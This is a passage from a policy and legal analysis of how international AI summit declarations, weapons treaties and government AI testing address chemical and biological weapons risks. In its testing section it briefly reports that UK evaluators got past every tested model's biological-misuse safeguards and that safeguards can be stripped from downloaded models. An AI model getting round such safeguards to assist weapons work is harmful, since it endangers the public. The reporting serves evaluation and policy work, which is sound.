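The Canadian prime minister's website lists 58 countries, including China, as signatories to the AI Action Summit statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. Another published list omits Cambodia, includes Estonia twice, and adds international bodies, research institutes, campaign groups and one AI company, Hugging Face. Neither list includes the United States or the United Kingdom. Israel and Saudi Arabia, which had signed the ministers' text at Seoul, are also missing from both.

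The New Delhi total grew over several weeks:

- On 20 February 2026, with the text still unpublished, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that more than 70 had signed. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he explained, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*.
- On 21 February he gave the total as 86 countries and two international organisations, as Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported.
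- By 26 February Global Government Forum had 89 countries and the EU.
- On 12 March Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) put the figure at 91 countries and organisations.

An undated list on an Indian embassy's website contains 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The countries include the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Saudi Arabia.

Britain's stated reason for refusing to sign the Paris declaration bears directly on weapons. A government spokesperson told the BBC that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security" (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated this almost word for word when writing to another member of the House of Lords five months later. Downing Street also denied that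 Britain was following the United States, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what in the Paris statement the British government disagreed with. The government's objection makes more sense as a complaint about what the statement left out, which included the serious misuse of AI. But the New Delhi text is no better on national security, and Britain endorsed it and does not appear to have explained what had changed.

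The United States did not give its reasons for not signing the Paris statement at the summit, the Law Gazette noted. Vice President JD Vance said there that he was "not here to talk about AI safety" and attacked burdensome regulation. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports wide speculation that the statement's language on diversity and inclusivity was part of the reason. The texts support this, since the Paris statement uses the words "diversity", "inclusive", "sustainable" and "gender equality", and none of these is in the New Delhi Declaration.

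American policy had not softened by the New Delhi summit. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said on 20 February that "we totally reject global governance of AI". The same day, the United States signed a separate declaration with India that promised an approach friendly to entrepreneurship. Brookings suggests that the United States may accept cooperation if it is voluntary and non-binding. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took the American signature as a sign that the agenda was "AI-industry approved".

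Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration for apparently opposite reasons. Britain said it wanted more on security, while the United States seems to have wanted less regulation and less language about inclusion. The New Delhi text visibly meets only the American concerns.

### Did the summits drop their most serious subject?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement published by the company. He said that international talks must deal more fully with security risks, and his first example was misuse by non-state actors, including for CBRN weapons. He wanted governments to make companies be open about their safety plans and to help measure CBRN risks, partly through outside evaluators. He also cited the international scientific report that nearly 100 experts had published before the summit.

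Safety campaigners were harsher. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI called the leaked draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. After New Delhi, the institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, told Nolan that participants had discussed national security risks and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that these subjects did not appear in the official outcome.

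Critics of this omission have a stronger case for biological weapons than for most AI harms. A government can regulate biased hiring software on its own territory whatever its neighbours do, but its own rules cannot protect its people from a contagious disease that somebody made elsewhere with help from a model released in a third country. Coordination between governments is most useful against this kind of danger, and TIME describes the summits as originally designed to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI. The ministers' promise to prepare proposals on severe-risk thresholds before Paris also lapsed, and the Paris statement did not mention it.

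By July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had each strengthened the safeguards on a new model as a precaution against chemical and biological misuse. The governments in New Delhi therefore had more reason to mention these weapons than the ministers in Seoul did, which makes the omission harder to defend.

Amodei has a commercial interest in the rules his competitors face, and the first concern he listed was keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states. But ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, which sell no AI models, reached much the same verdict on Paris.

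### Was the wider agenda justified?

Many people welcomed the change. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, who publish through Oxford's institute for AI ethics, called the Paris text a "welcome shift" away from rhetoric about AI safety and existential threats, although they thought the summit had missed other opportunities. Civil society groups had raised a similar objection to this rhetoric at Bletchley.

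The countries taking part had also changed. Twenty-eight countries agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and most of the governments that endorsed the New Delhi text have no frontier developer to supervise. India was the first host from the developing world, and it opened the event to 300,000 people. Brookings describes a widespread fear of exclusion, through economic and regulatory barriers or through AI systems that do not fit local needs. A sentence about nerve agents does nothing for a health ministry that cannot afford computing power, or whose patients speak a language that the models handle badly, whereas access to AI could improve care there now.

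Defenders of the new agenda can also argue that the summits were never a good place for work on weapons. Leaders meet for a day or two, and testing a model for dangerous biology takes specialists and often secrecy. Brookings found that safety was "persisting as an implementation challenge" for people who work on tests and standards. The American AI safety institute, since renamed, still convened an international network, and Yoshua Bengio presented a new edition of the scientific report in New Delhi. The Seoul statement also supports this view, since naming the weapons there did not produce the threshold ministers had hoped for.

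This is a good defence of how the leaders spent their time, but it does not explain why the declarations don't mention these weapons even briefly. The Bletchley declaration was short, yet it covered fairness, privacy and biotechnology. At Seoul, ministers from India, Indonesia and Rwanda had named the weapons in a statement that also covers innovation and inclusivity. Poorer countries, whose hospitals would struggle most in an epidemic, have as much reason as anyone to want the subject included.

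Neither declaration asks the AI safety institutes, the OPCW or the members of the BWC to take on the subject, so saying that governments moved it to specialist bodies would also overstate what they did. Specialists continued work they had already begun, and leaders stopped mentioning the subject.

The hosts' wish for more signatures may explain the missing sentence better. China endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations but not the Seoul statement. The New Delhi signatories also included Egypt and Israel, which are not parties to the CWC. A host trying to "maximize the number" has good reason to avoid subjects that could cause disagreement. But Israel had accepted wording on these weapons at Seoul, and no government is known to have objected to such wording at Paris or New Delhi.

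### Did leaders return to the subject in 2026?

Governments and companies have addressed these weapons elsewhere, though mostly in smaller groups. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Under the accord, the companies are to monitor their models during training and deployment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

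This is more explicit than the companies' commitments at Seoul, which mention neither biology nor chemistry. The accord also calls for four layers of control: monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. But it sets no threshold for dangerous capabilities, and the companies do not promise to withhold a model that they cannot make safe. The accord also neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor prescribes a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

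The accord is voluntary, and its signatories say only that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law as the technology evolves. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The administration is hostile to global governance but is evidently willing to name these threats in an American text.

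Talks between the United States and China have been vaguer. Before Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) urged the two governments to keep AI models from helping bad actors acquire biological or chemical weapons. It cited an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refused requests about bioweapons less reliably than American models did. Analysts told AFP that AI-designed bioweapons worried both leaders.

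After the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. The Seoul ministers had a similar concern, but theirs was about what a model might help someone do, including a model that anyone can lawfully use.

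In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, had urged them in *Trump-Xi Summit* to use that meeting to begin filling a "leadership vacuum" on AI and bioweapons. As the Greek outlet InfoCom observed, the White House announcement does not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would disclose. It is therefore unclear whether an attempted attack with an AI-designed toxin would qualify.

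Bessent gave more detail before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and alerting each other to serious incidents. Experts could discuss biological tests as part of sharing good practice in testing. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent afterwards reported an agreement on keeping humans involved in military decisions, but the leaders did not put it in any written statement.

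CBRN misuse returned most clearly in a French text, the Paris Call of November 2026, which includes a passage on it. The statement France circulated as host twenty-one months earlier did not mention the subject. But the new text started with six states, compared with 58 for the earlier one.

The plans for the next full summit, in Geneva in June 2027, do not yet include the subject, and the hosts have not published a draft declaration. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* reported that Switzerland has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to carry out its objectives. The objective of responsible AI development is broad enough to cover weapons, and the motions before the Swiss parliament would push the government toward covering them. The United Arab Emirates, which signed in both Paris and New Delhi, will host the following summit,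 in 2028.

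## Do the summit texts add anything to treaty obligations?

The summit texts create no new legal duties about chemical or biological weapons. Only the Seoul Ministerial Statement names the rules that already ban them, though the companies' commitments refer to those rules indirectly. The table covers the main texts from October 2023 to February 2026.

| Text | Names the BWC, the CWC or Resolution 1540? | Closest wording |
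|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct | No | Cites human rights law and two sets of guidelines for businesses |
| Bletchley Declaration | No | "existing international fora"; "applicable legal frameworks" |
| Seoul Declaration and annex | No | Support for the practical use of the G7 code |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Indirectly | Thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party" |
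| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Yes, all three | "acting consistently with relevant international law" |
| Paris summit statement | No | International laws "including humanitarian law and human rights law" |
| New Delhi Declaration | No | "potential security aspects" |

### The duties states already have

Article I of the BWC commits members never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins that have no peaceful justification. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. Article IV requires each member to "prohibit and prevent" these activities on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control.

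Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to transfer the banned items to "any recipient whatsoever", but its ban on assistance mentions only states, groups of states and international organisations. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN disarmament office, describes the article more broadly, as a promise not to assist "anyone" to acquire biological weapons. At later review conferences, members agreed that the article covers recipients at every level, including those below the level of a state, so the gap matters less than it once did.

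The CWC is broader on this point. In Article I, members promise not to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and not to assist "anyone", "in any way", to do what the treaty forbids. Article VII requires each member to make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do anything the treaty forbids a state to do. A member must therefore make it illegal for a company to help somebody produce a chemical weapon, and this is the requirement in the two treaties that bears most directly on AI developers.

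The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) has three main operative paragraphs, all binding:

- **Paragraph 1.** States must not support non-state actors that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
- **Paragraph 2.** States must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use such weapons, and that also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and financing.
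- **Paragraph 3.** States must control "related materials", through measures such as physical protection, border checks and export controls.

The term "non-state actor" covers ordinary technology companies as well as terrorist groups. A company that knowingly helped a customer make a nerve agent would itself be one of the non-state actors that paragraph 2 requires governments to restrain.

### The general purpose criterion

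Both treaties define a banned weapon mainly by its intended use, an approach known as the general purpose criterion. Under the CWC, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water worldwide. The Syrian government also used it as a weapon, as the chemist Marc-Michael Blum notes in a compendium from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2025).

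The CWC lists chemicals in schedules, which mainly determine what members must declare and what inspectors can check. An unlisted substance is still a chemical weapon if someone makes it to poison people. The BWC has no list, and it covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production".

This matters for AI because a model might propose a toxic molecule that nobody has made before. Governments would not need to amend either treaty to ban it, since the ban would apply as soon as somebody set out to develop the molecule as a weapon.

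An AI model that proposed a chemical or biological weapon would almost never be a banned weapon itself, because it is neither a chemical nor a pathogen, and the treaties cover equipment only if it was designed for hostile use. A government that built a model specifically to invent nerve agents for its army would probably be breaking the ban on developing weapons, but that reasoning does not extend to a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot.

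The criterion also creates a practical problem for developers. A toxicologist and a poisoner may ask a model identical questions, and the model usually has only the conversation from which to judge their intent, whereas a court can examine what a person bought, wrote and planned.

### What must a state do about its AI companies?

The clearest treaty obligation concerns people who use AI. If a person in a member state uses a chatbot to make a toxin for an attack, that state must already have a law against it, though the law need not mention AI.

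It is harder to decide when the company has assisted. If a developer learns that a customer is making a nerve agent and keeps answering his questions, nearly any legal system would treat that as assistance, and a CWC member whose laws permitted it would be failing in its duty under Article VII. If the developer blocks such requests but an attacker gets around the safeguards, few people would say the company had helped him in any legal sense.

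The real dispute is about a developer whose own tests show that a model would substantially help novices, and who then releases it for anyone to download. The developer knows about the general danger but not about any particular attacker. The treaties do not define "assist", and criminal law in many countries requires a helper to know about the crime or intend it. A prosecutor could point to the words "in any way". The developer could reply that on this reading the publisher of a chemistry textbook would be guilty too. That reply gets weaker as the uplift grows, because a model that shows a beginner where his own synthesis went wrong is doing something that no textbook does. Still, I would be surprised if many courts convicted a company on general knowledge alone. <br>

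Even where the company has not assisted anyone, its government may still have to act, because BWC members must "prevent" as well as prohibit. In 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia under the Genocide Convention, the International Court of Justice held that a similar duty requires a state to use all means reasonably available to it, starting when it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. The court limited its reasoning to that convention, so it applies to the BWC only by analogy. If the same reasoning were applied, a government that knew a domestic model could guide novices to a pathogen and did nothing would have a weak legal defence, but a successful attack alone would not put a government in breach if it had taken sensible precautions.

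Human rights law may support the same conclusion. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have a positive duty to regulate AI because they must protect the right to life. On this view, developers who go ahead despite a grave risk deserve heightened responsibility, even if they could not predict exactly what their system would do. After an attack, the state would have to investigate and prosecute the people responsible for the system. The argument is more persuasive for a duty to investigate than for a duty to prevent, because human rights courts have usually asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to life, and a model's test score is rarely evidence of such a risk.

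None of these rules specifies which precautions a government must take. The treaties leave that choice to each member's constitutional process, so a government could license developers, test models before release, or rely on ordinary criminal law and the police.

### Does Resolution 1540 cover AI models?

Writers on the resolution and its critics disagree more about how much of the existing text already applies to AI than about the danger. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, argues that dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, "seem to be excluded" because the provisions concern applications with the specific purpose of spreading weapons. She wants the Security Council to extend the resolution explicitly to AI and issue guidelines.

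The definition of "related materials" makes Punzi's reading doubtful. It includes technology that "could be used" to design or produce these weapons, which roughly describes dual-use technology. But the technology must also be covered by a relevant treaty or multilateral arrangement, or be on a national control list. A dual-use AI model is therefore outside paragraph 3 until somebody lists it, and the resolution does not oblige any state to do so. Punzi is right that there is a gap, but it exists because the lists don't include such models.

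The gap is also limited to paragraph 3. Paragraph 2 requires laws against assisting a weapon-maker, whatever tool the helper uses.

Listing a model would be awkward in practice. UNICRI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article from the UN's crime and justice research institute, describes difficulties that include defining which AI items to control and verifying what a buyer will do with them. Customs officers can stop a fermenter at a border and ask where it is going, but foreign customers can download a model or use it online. The article therefore emphasizes assessing the user more than the destination. Nicolini's *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* also finds the resolution inadequate for intangible, dual-use AI, but its main subject is AI-enabled weapons in war, with a case study from Libya.

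Blum recommends that governments prepare amended rules now but delay putting them into effect until the risks and benefits are clearer. In the meantime, he recommends that they watch the industry closely, especially smaller companies that use AI in chemistry, which may be more exposed to malicious actors than large ones. The risk of waiting is that a dangerous model could become freely available first, and no later export control could recall it.

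### What does the Seoul reference add?

In the AI Seoul Summit statement, ministers "affirm the continuing importance" of acting consistently with existing law. The word "continuing" suggests they did not think they were creating new obligations. A state that ignored the sentence would break the law only if it also broke one of the instruments the sentence cites.

A non-binding text can still influence how lawyers interpret a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter takes account of later agreements among a treaty's parties about its meaning, and of later practice that shows such an agreement. The Seoul statement does not meet that standard. Twenty-six of its 27 signatory states belong to the BWC, but *Biological weapons and health security threats*, published by SIPRI, puts the treaty's membership at 190 in 2025. The ministers also took no position on any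 disputed point, such as whether releasing a model without safeguards may amount to assistance under the CWC. They only followed a sentence about the danger with one about the law.

Customary law is another possible route to legal obligation. It forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium suggests that endorsing a different non-binding text, a political declaration on military AI that 52 states had endorsed, reflects state practice and "could theoretically contribute" to customary law if the states also believed they had a legal duty. The Seoul ministerial statement had about half as many signatories and mostly describes plans and ambitions, which is not how governments usually express a belief that the law binds them.

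The sentence therefore restates existing duties. It may still have an indirect legal effect, because a duty to prevent harm depends partly on what a government knew. Since May 2024, the signatories have had difficulty claiming that nobody could have foreseen AI assistance with these weapons. The ministers also recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models "in our respective jurisdictions" and in promoting credible outside evaluations. A lawyer could cite that as evidence of what a careful government would do.

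This effect is probably modest. Punzi points out that in resolutions of 2016 and 2022 the Security Council had already expressed grave concern about the use of rapid scientific advances to spread these weapons. The ministers at Seoul made this general warning specific to AI models.

### Israel and "each state's obligations"

The ministers ended their sentence on international law with the words "in accordance with each state's obligations". This qualification was useful because states' obligations differ. Israel, for example, is outside the BWC and signed the CWC in 1993 without ratifying it. It should therefore not act to defeat the CWC's purpose, but it does not have to declare stockpiles or admit OPCW inspectors.

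Because of the qualification, Israel's signature at Seoul affirmed only the duties it already had. The signature might otherwise have looked like a promise to follow two treaties Israel has not accepted. The phrase also mattered for Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which signed too but do not belong to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty protecting the right to life. No government appears to have explained who asked for the phrase.

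Resolution 1540 binds Israel like every other UN member. Israel must ban private people and companies from making these weapons or helping others make them, which is the danger the ministers described. Its position differs from that of states that have joined the conventions mainly in what the state itself may do. The Security Council left that difference in place by specifying that the resolution does not alter anyone's rights and duties under the conventions, and it only "calls upon" states to promote wider membership.

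Israel was also the only country at Bletchley that had not joined the BWC, though Frank claimed in his debrief for CSIS that every country there had. The mistake barely weakens his argument that agreement should be easy, since Israel accepted the Seoul wording six months later.

### What could it mean for a threshold to "align"?

Under the Seoul commitments, as reproduced by AGORA, the companies' thresholds should align with their home governments' international agreements. Most of these thresholds concern very large attacks, but the treaties apply at any scale.

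Suppose a company sets its threshold at help with attacks that could kill 1,000 people. Its tests show that a new model could guide someone with a chemistry degree through making a few grams of a nerve agent, enough to murder one person but not to attack a crowd. The model is below the threshold, so the company's framework does not require extra safeguards. Under the CWC, those few grams are a chemical weapon because their maker intends to kill someone with them. The treaty requires the maker's government to make it a crime to produce them or to help someone else do so.

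Small attacks matter in this field. Blum notes that chemical weapons have been used more often in recent years than other weapons of mass destruction, citing the attempted poisonings of Sergei Skripal in 2018 and Alexei Navalny in 2020, among others. Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Tokyo killed 13 people, and a company that counted only expected deaths might put even that attack below a threshold of 1,000.

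The treaties also have no equivalent of uplift. A chemist who knowingly advises a poisoner has assisted him even if the same advice was available in a library. A company assessing uplift would compare its model with the library and might conclude that the model's help made almost no difference.

Read most strictly, "align" would require a company to treat any help with any banned weapon as intolerable. This cannot work as a capability threshold. Every model that can teach chemistry gives some help, so the company would have to withdraw nearly all its products. The treaties' prohibitions also depend on the user's intention, which a test of the model cannot measure.

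A looser reading is that a threshold must not permit what the treaties forbid. The invented company could satisfy this by banning all weapons work in its terms of use and training the model to refuse it at any scale, while reserving its most expensive safeguards for mass-casualty risks. The threshold would then determine how much protection a model needs, and nobody could take it as permission for smaller attacks. But if the company did nothing about attacks that would kill fewer than 1,000 people, its policy would be hard to describe as aligned with a treaty that bans even a single poisoning.

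Alignment could also mean covering the same kinds of weapon as the treaties. A framework that names only biological threats, as those of G42 and Magic do, leaves out chemical weapons, which are the subject of the CWC. Both companies' home governments are parties to that treaty. A threshold that relied on a fixed list of pathogens would miss a newly designed one, which the BWC covers. A company could meet this requirement and an outsider could check it, so this reading seems the most useful of the three when combined with a refusal rule for smaller attacks. The commitments do not make clear which reading the companies intended.

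Governments are not "party" to a Security Council decision such as Resolution 1540 in the way they are to a treaty, so a company could argue that the promise covers the two conventions but not the resolution.

Thresholds add something the treaties lack, since neither convention requires anyone to measure what a model can do. Developers apply thresholds before release, when no attacker has yet appeared, whereas criminal law mostly deals with people who have already begun to plan or act.

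### Have the treaty bodies taken up the summit texts?

It is unclear whether any official BWC or OPCW document cites a summit text. A citation would matter most if a treaty's members adopted it together, since a citation in one government's working paper would show only that government's opinion. At a 1996 review conference, for example, BWC members agreed that using biological weapons violates Article I, although the article does not list use among the banned activities. A similar agreement that the ban on assistance covers AI models would carry far more legal weight than the Seoul statement.

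The recommendations on AI and biotechnology from INHR and CNAS (2025), two organisations that run an expert dialogue on AI, are unofficial, although they appear on the UN disarmament office's meetings website. The organisations' working group met experts at the BWC in Geneva and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai during 2025. Its members took part as individuals, and the recommendations do not necessarily reflect all their views.

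The other is the InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024), a report on a simulated meeting in Trieste in February 2024. To test how a scientific advisory body for the BWC might work, scientists from all five UN regional groups discussed the benefits and risks of AI for biosecurity. The convention had no such body at the time, whereas the OPCW has long had a scientific advisory board. Neither document binds BWC members, so a reference to Bletchley or Seoul in either would not change their treaty obligations.

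## What testing and scientific assessment followed from the summits?

Since the Bletchley summit, Britain has tested more than 30 AI models. It has found that recent models answer hard biology questions better than specialists do and help untrained people plan laboratory work. The evidence that they help untrained people carry out that work is much weaker. In the largest published trial, 5.2% of novices with AI completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

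The summits led directly to only some of this research. Governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the science. The international network of testing institutes began at Seoul, but the British and American institutes also had domestic origins and might well have existed without the summits. A private research group ran the trial of novices independently of the summits.

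### The British and American institutes

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley, but the institute grew out of a taskforce the government had set up in spring 2023, before it announced the summit. The United States announced its own institute the same week, within the standards agency NIST. President Biden had just signed an executive order that gave NIST work on AI testing, so the summit probably affected the timing of the announcement more than the decision to create the institute.

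According to the UK government's record, participants in Bletchley's session on testing agreed that tests should look for harmful capabilities in areas such as national security, both before and after a model's release, but did not mention chemistry or biology. In the United States, NIST announced a taskforce on national security risks in November 2024, with a remit that explicitly included chemical and biological security. The taskforce's members come from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, among others. Some of them can use classified weapons knowledge that AI companies lack.

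The British and American governments both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Chemical and biological misuse remained among both bodies' priorities, and the British government gave it as an example of the serious risks the renamed institute would focus on.

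The institutes can see models before release only if companies consent. The American institute made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and these continue under revised terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that developers may give it models with their safeguards reduced or removed. This makes the tests more informative, because a model that refuses every question about toxins scores zero even if it could answer them all correctly.

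In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and both tests included biology. Britain appears to have published more of its biological findings than the United States, though it took two years to do so. Until December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute mostly shared its results within government and with the companies.

### What did the British tests find?

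The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. For one evaluation, the institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. People with PhDs or equivalent professional experience answered the questions first, scoring 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The institute then put the questions to the models, normally ten times each.

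A model first outscored the biologists in early 2024. By 2025 the best score was about 60% higher than theirs. Models improved more slowly in chemistry. On questions about troubleshooting experiments, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the specialists.

In another evaluation, a model writes complete instructions for a laboratory procedure. Two other models grade the result from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that at least one essential part is missing. Staff checked the grading by trying some of the instructions in a laboratory. Models first wrote workable instructions in late 2024.

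To measure uplift, the institute also asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a virology experiment. Those with AI had 4.7 times higher odds of producing a workable plan than those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

How much an odds ratio of 4.7 raises the success rate depends on how often the internet group succeeded. If 10% of that group had succeeded, the figure for the AI group would be about 34%, more than three times as high. If half had succeeded, it would be about 82%, an increase of roughly two-thirds. The institute did not publish the underlying percentages, so readers cannot tell which case is closer. Either effect would be substantial, but it was measured on a written plan.

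The institute says that in its laboratory studies, novices with access to a model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It has not released the numbers or said how novices did without a model. The heavier users may have succeeded more often because they were more persistent.

The institute's staff also try to get around models' safeguards, and they have succeeded on every system they have tested. An expert needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Biology is among the best defended subjects. But people can cheaply remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and the developer cannot repair that copy.

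The institute does not name the models in its charts, and it withholds details of the riskiest tests, so outsiders have to trust the results.

### Did the international network test for these weapons?

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has not covered chemical or biological misuse in any of its three joint tests. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the network at the Seoul summit, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). In its mission statement, the network said it was building on the leaders' Statement of Intent from Seoul.

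| Joint test | Subjects | Models |
|---|---|---|
| First, autumn 2024 | School arithmetic, reading comprehension, academic knowledge in 14 languages | Llama 3.1 405B |
| Second | Privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and resistance to attacks on safeguards, in ten languages | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 |
| Third, results in July 2025 | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud, cyberattacks | AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools |

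The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes mainly wanted to find out whether several governments could run the same test and get the same result. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) reports that American, British and Singaporean teams gave one model the same school arithmetic problems. The model initially scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the American one. The teams traced the gap to differences in how their software read the answers and how long it allowed them to be. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

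In biology, a gap of that size could lead two careful laboratories to put the same model on opposite sides of OpenAI's 80% mark for High.

The second exercise found that safeguards generally worked slightly less well in other languages than in English (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). Its questions on violent crime covered subjects such as murder, but it had no category for chemical or biological weapons. Developers protect that subject with extra filters, so the gap between English and other languages could be smaller or larger there. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) likewise described testing methods as the main purpose of the third exercise.

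The members have not explained why they left out these weapons. One likely reason is that they could safely publish questions about fraud, but a good set of questions about pathogens is itself sensitive. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute has since argued that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold details such as CBRN test data. Britain and the United States did test models on biology together, which suggests that governments would rather do this work with a close ally than in a group of ten.

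In December 2025 the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with no change in membership. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced Britain as coordinator of the network, which the United States had chaired first. At a meeting in Seoul in 2026, the network completed its first guidance document, which advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, getting a model's best performance and keeping records. This advice could also help people who test models for biological risks, because a badly run test can make a capable model look harmless. The members plan to work on AI agents next.

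### What does the International AI Safety Report conclude?

Yoshua Bengio and his fellow experts published an interim version of the International AI Safety Report in time for the Seoul summit and the first full edition in January 2025. The full edition concluded that new models could write better technical plans for making pathogens and toxins than people with PhDs could. The experts were unsure how useful such plans would be to novices in practice.

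The second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026. Its experts found that models could provide laboratory instructions, help with failed experiments and answer technical questions, and so reduce some barriers to making chemical and biological weapons. But "substantial uncertainty" remained about the effect on real-world risk, because building such a weapon involves many practical difficulties, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

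The experts also noted that several companies had added safeguards to their 2025 models because they "could not exclude the possibility" that the models could help novices develop such weapons, as quoted in Intelligibberish's blog post *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026). *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a University of Virginia comparison of the two editions, describes the past year as a "fundamental shift" in how AI relates to biological research.

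The experts' confidence about actual attacks changed less than that phrase suggests. In both editions, they were fairly sure what models can write but unsure what a would-be attacker could achieve with their output.

Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues), but the experts had full discretion over the text. On the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The experts' discretion protects the report from the kind of softening that diplomats gave the draft Bletchley Declaration. But because governments do not approve the text, nominating a panel member does not mean that a government has accepted the findings.

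The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) notes that the experts do not recommend specific policies. They published the second edition two weeks before the New Delhi summit to inform the discussions there, but it had no visible effect on the declaration.

### Did GPT-4 make attacks "slightly easier"?

In January 2024, researchers published two experiments relevant to the Bletchley roundtable's claim that GPT-4 made it "slightly easier" to design biological or chemical weapons.

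RAND had teams plan a biological attack on paper, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. It found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how workable their plans were. The models sometimes refused to answer, so the experiment may have understated how much they could help.

OpenAI avoided that problem by giving specialists a version of GPT-4 that would answer dangerous questions. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and gave half of each group access to a model in addition to the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the biologists with a model averaged 0.88 points higher than those without one, and the students averaged 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

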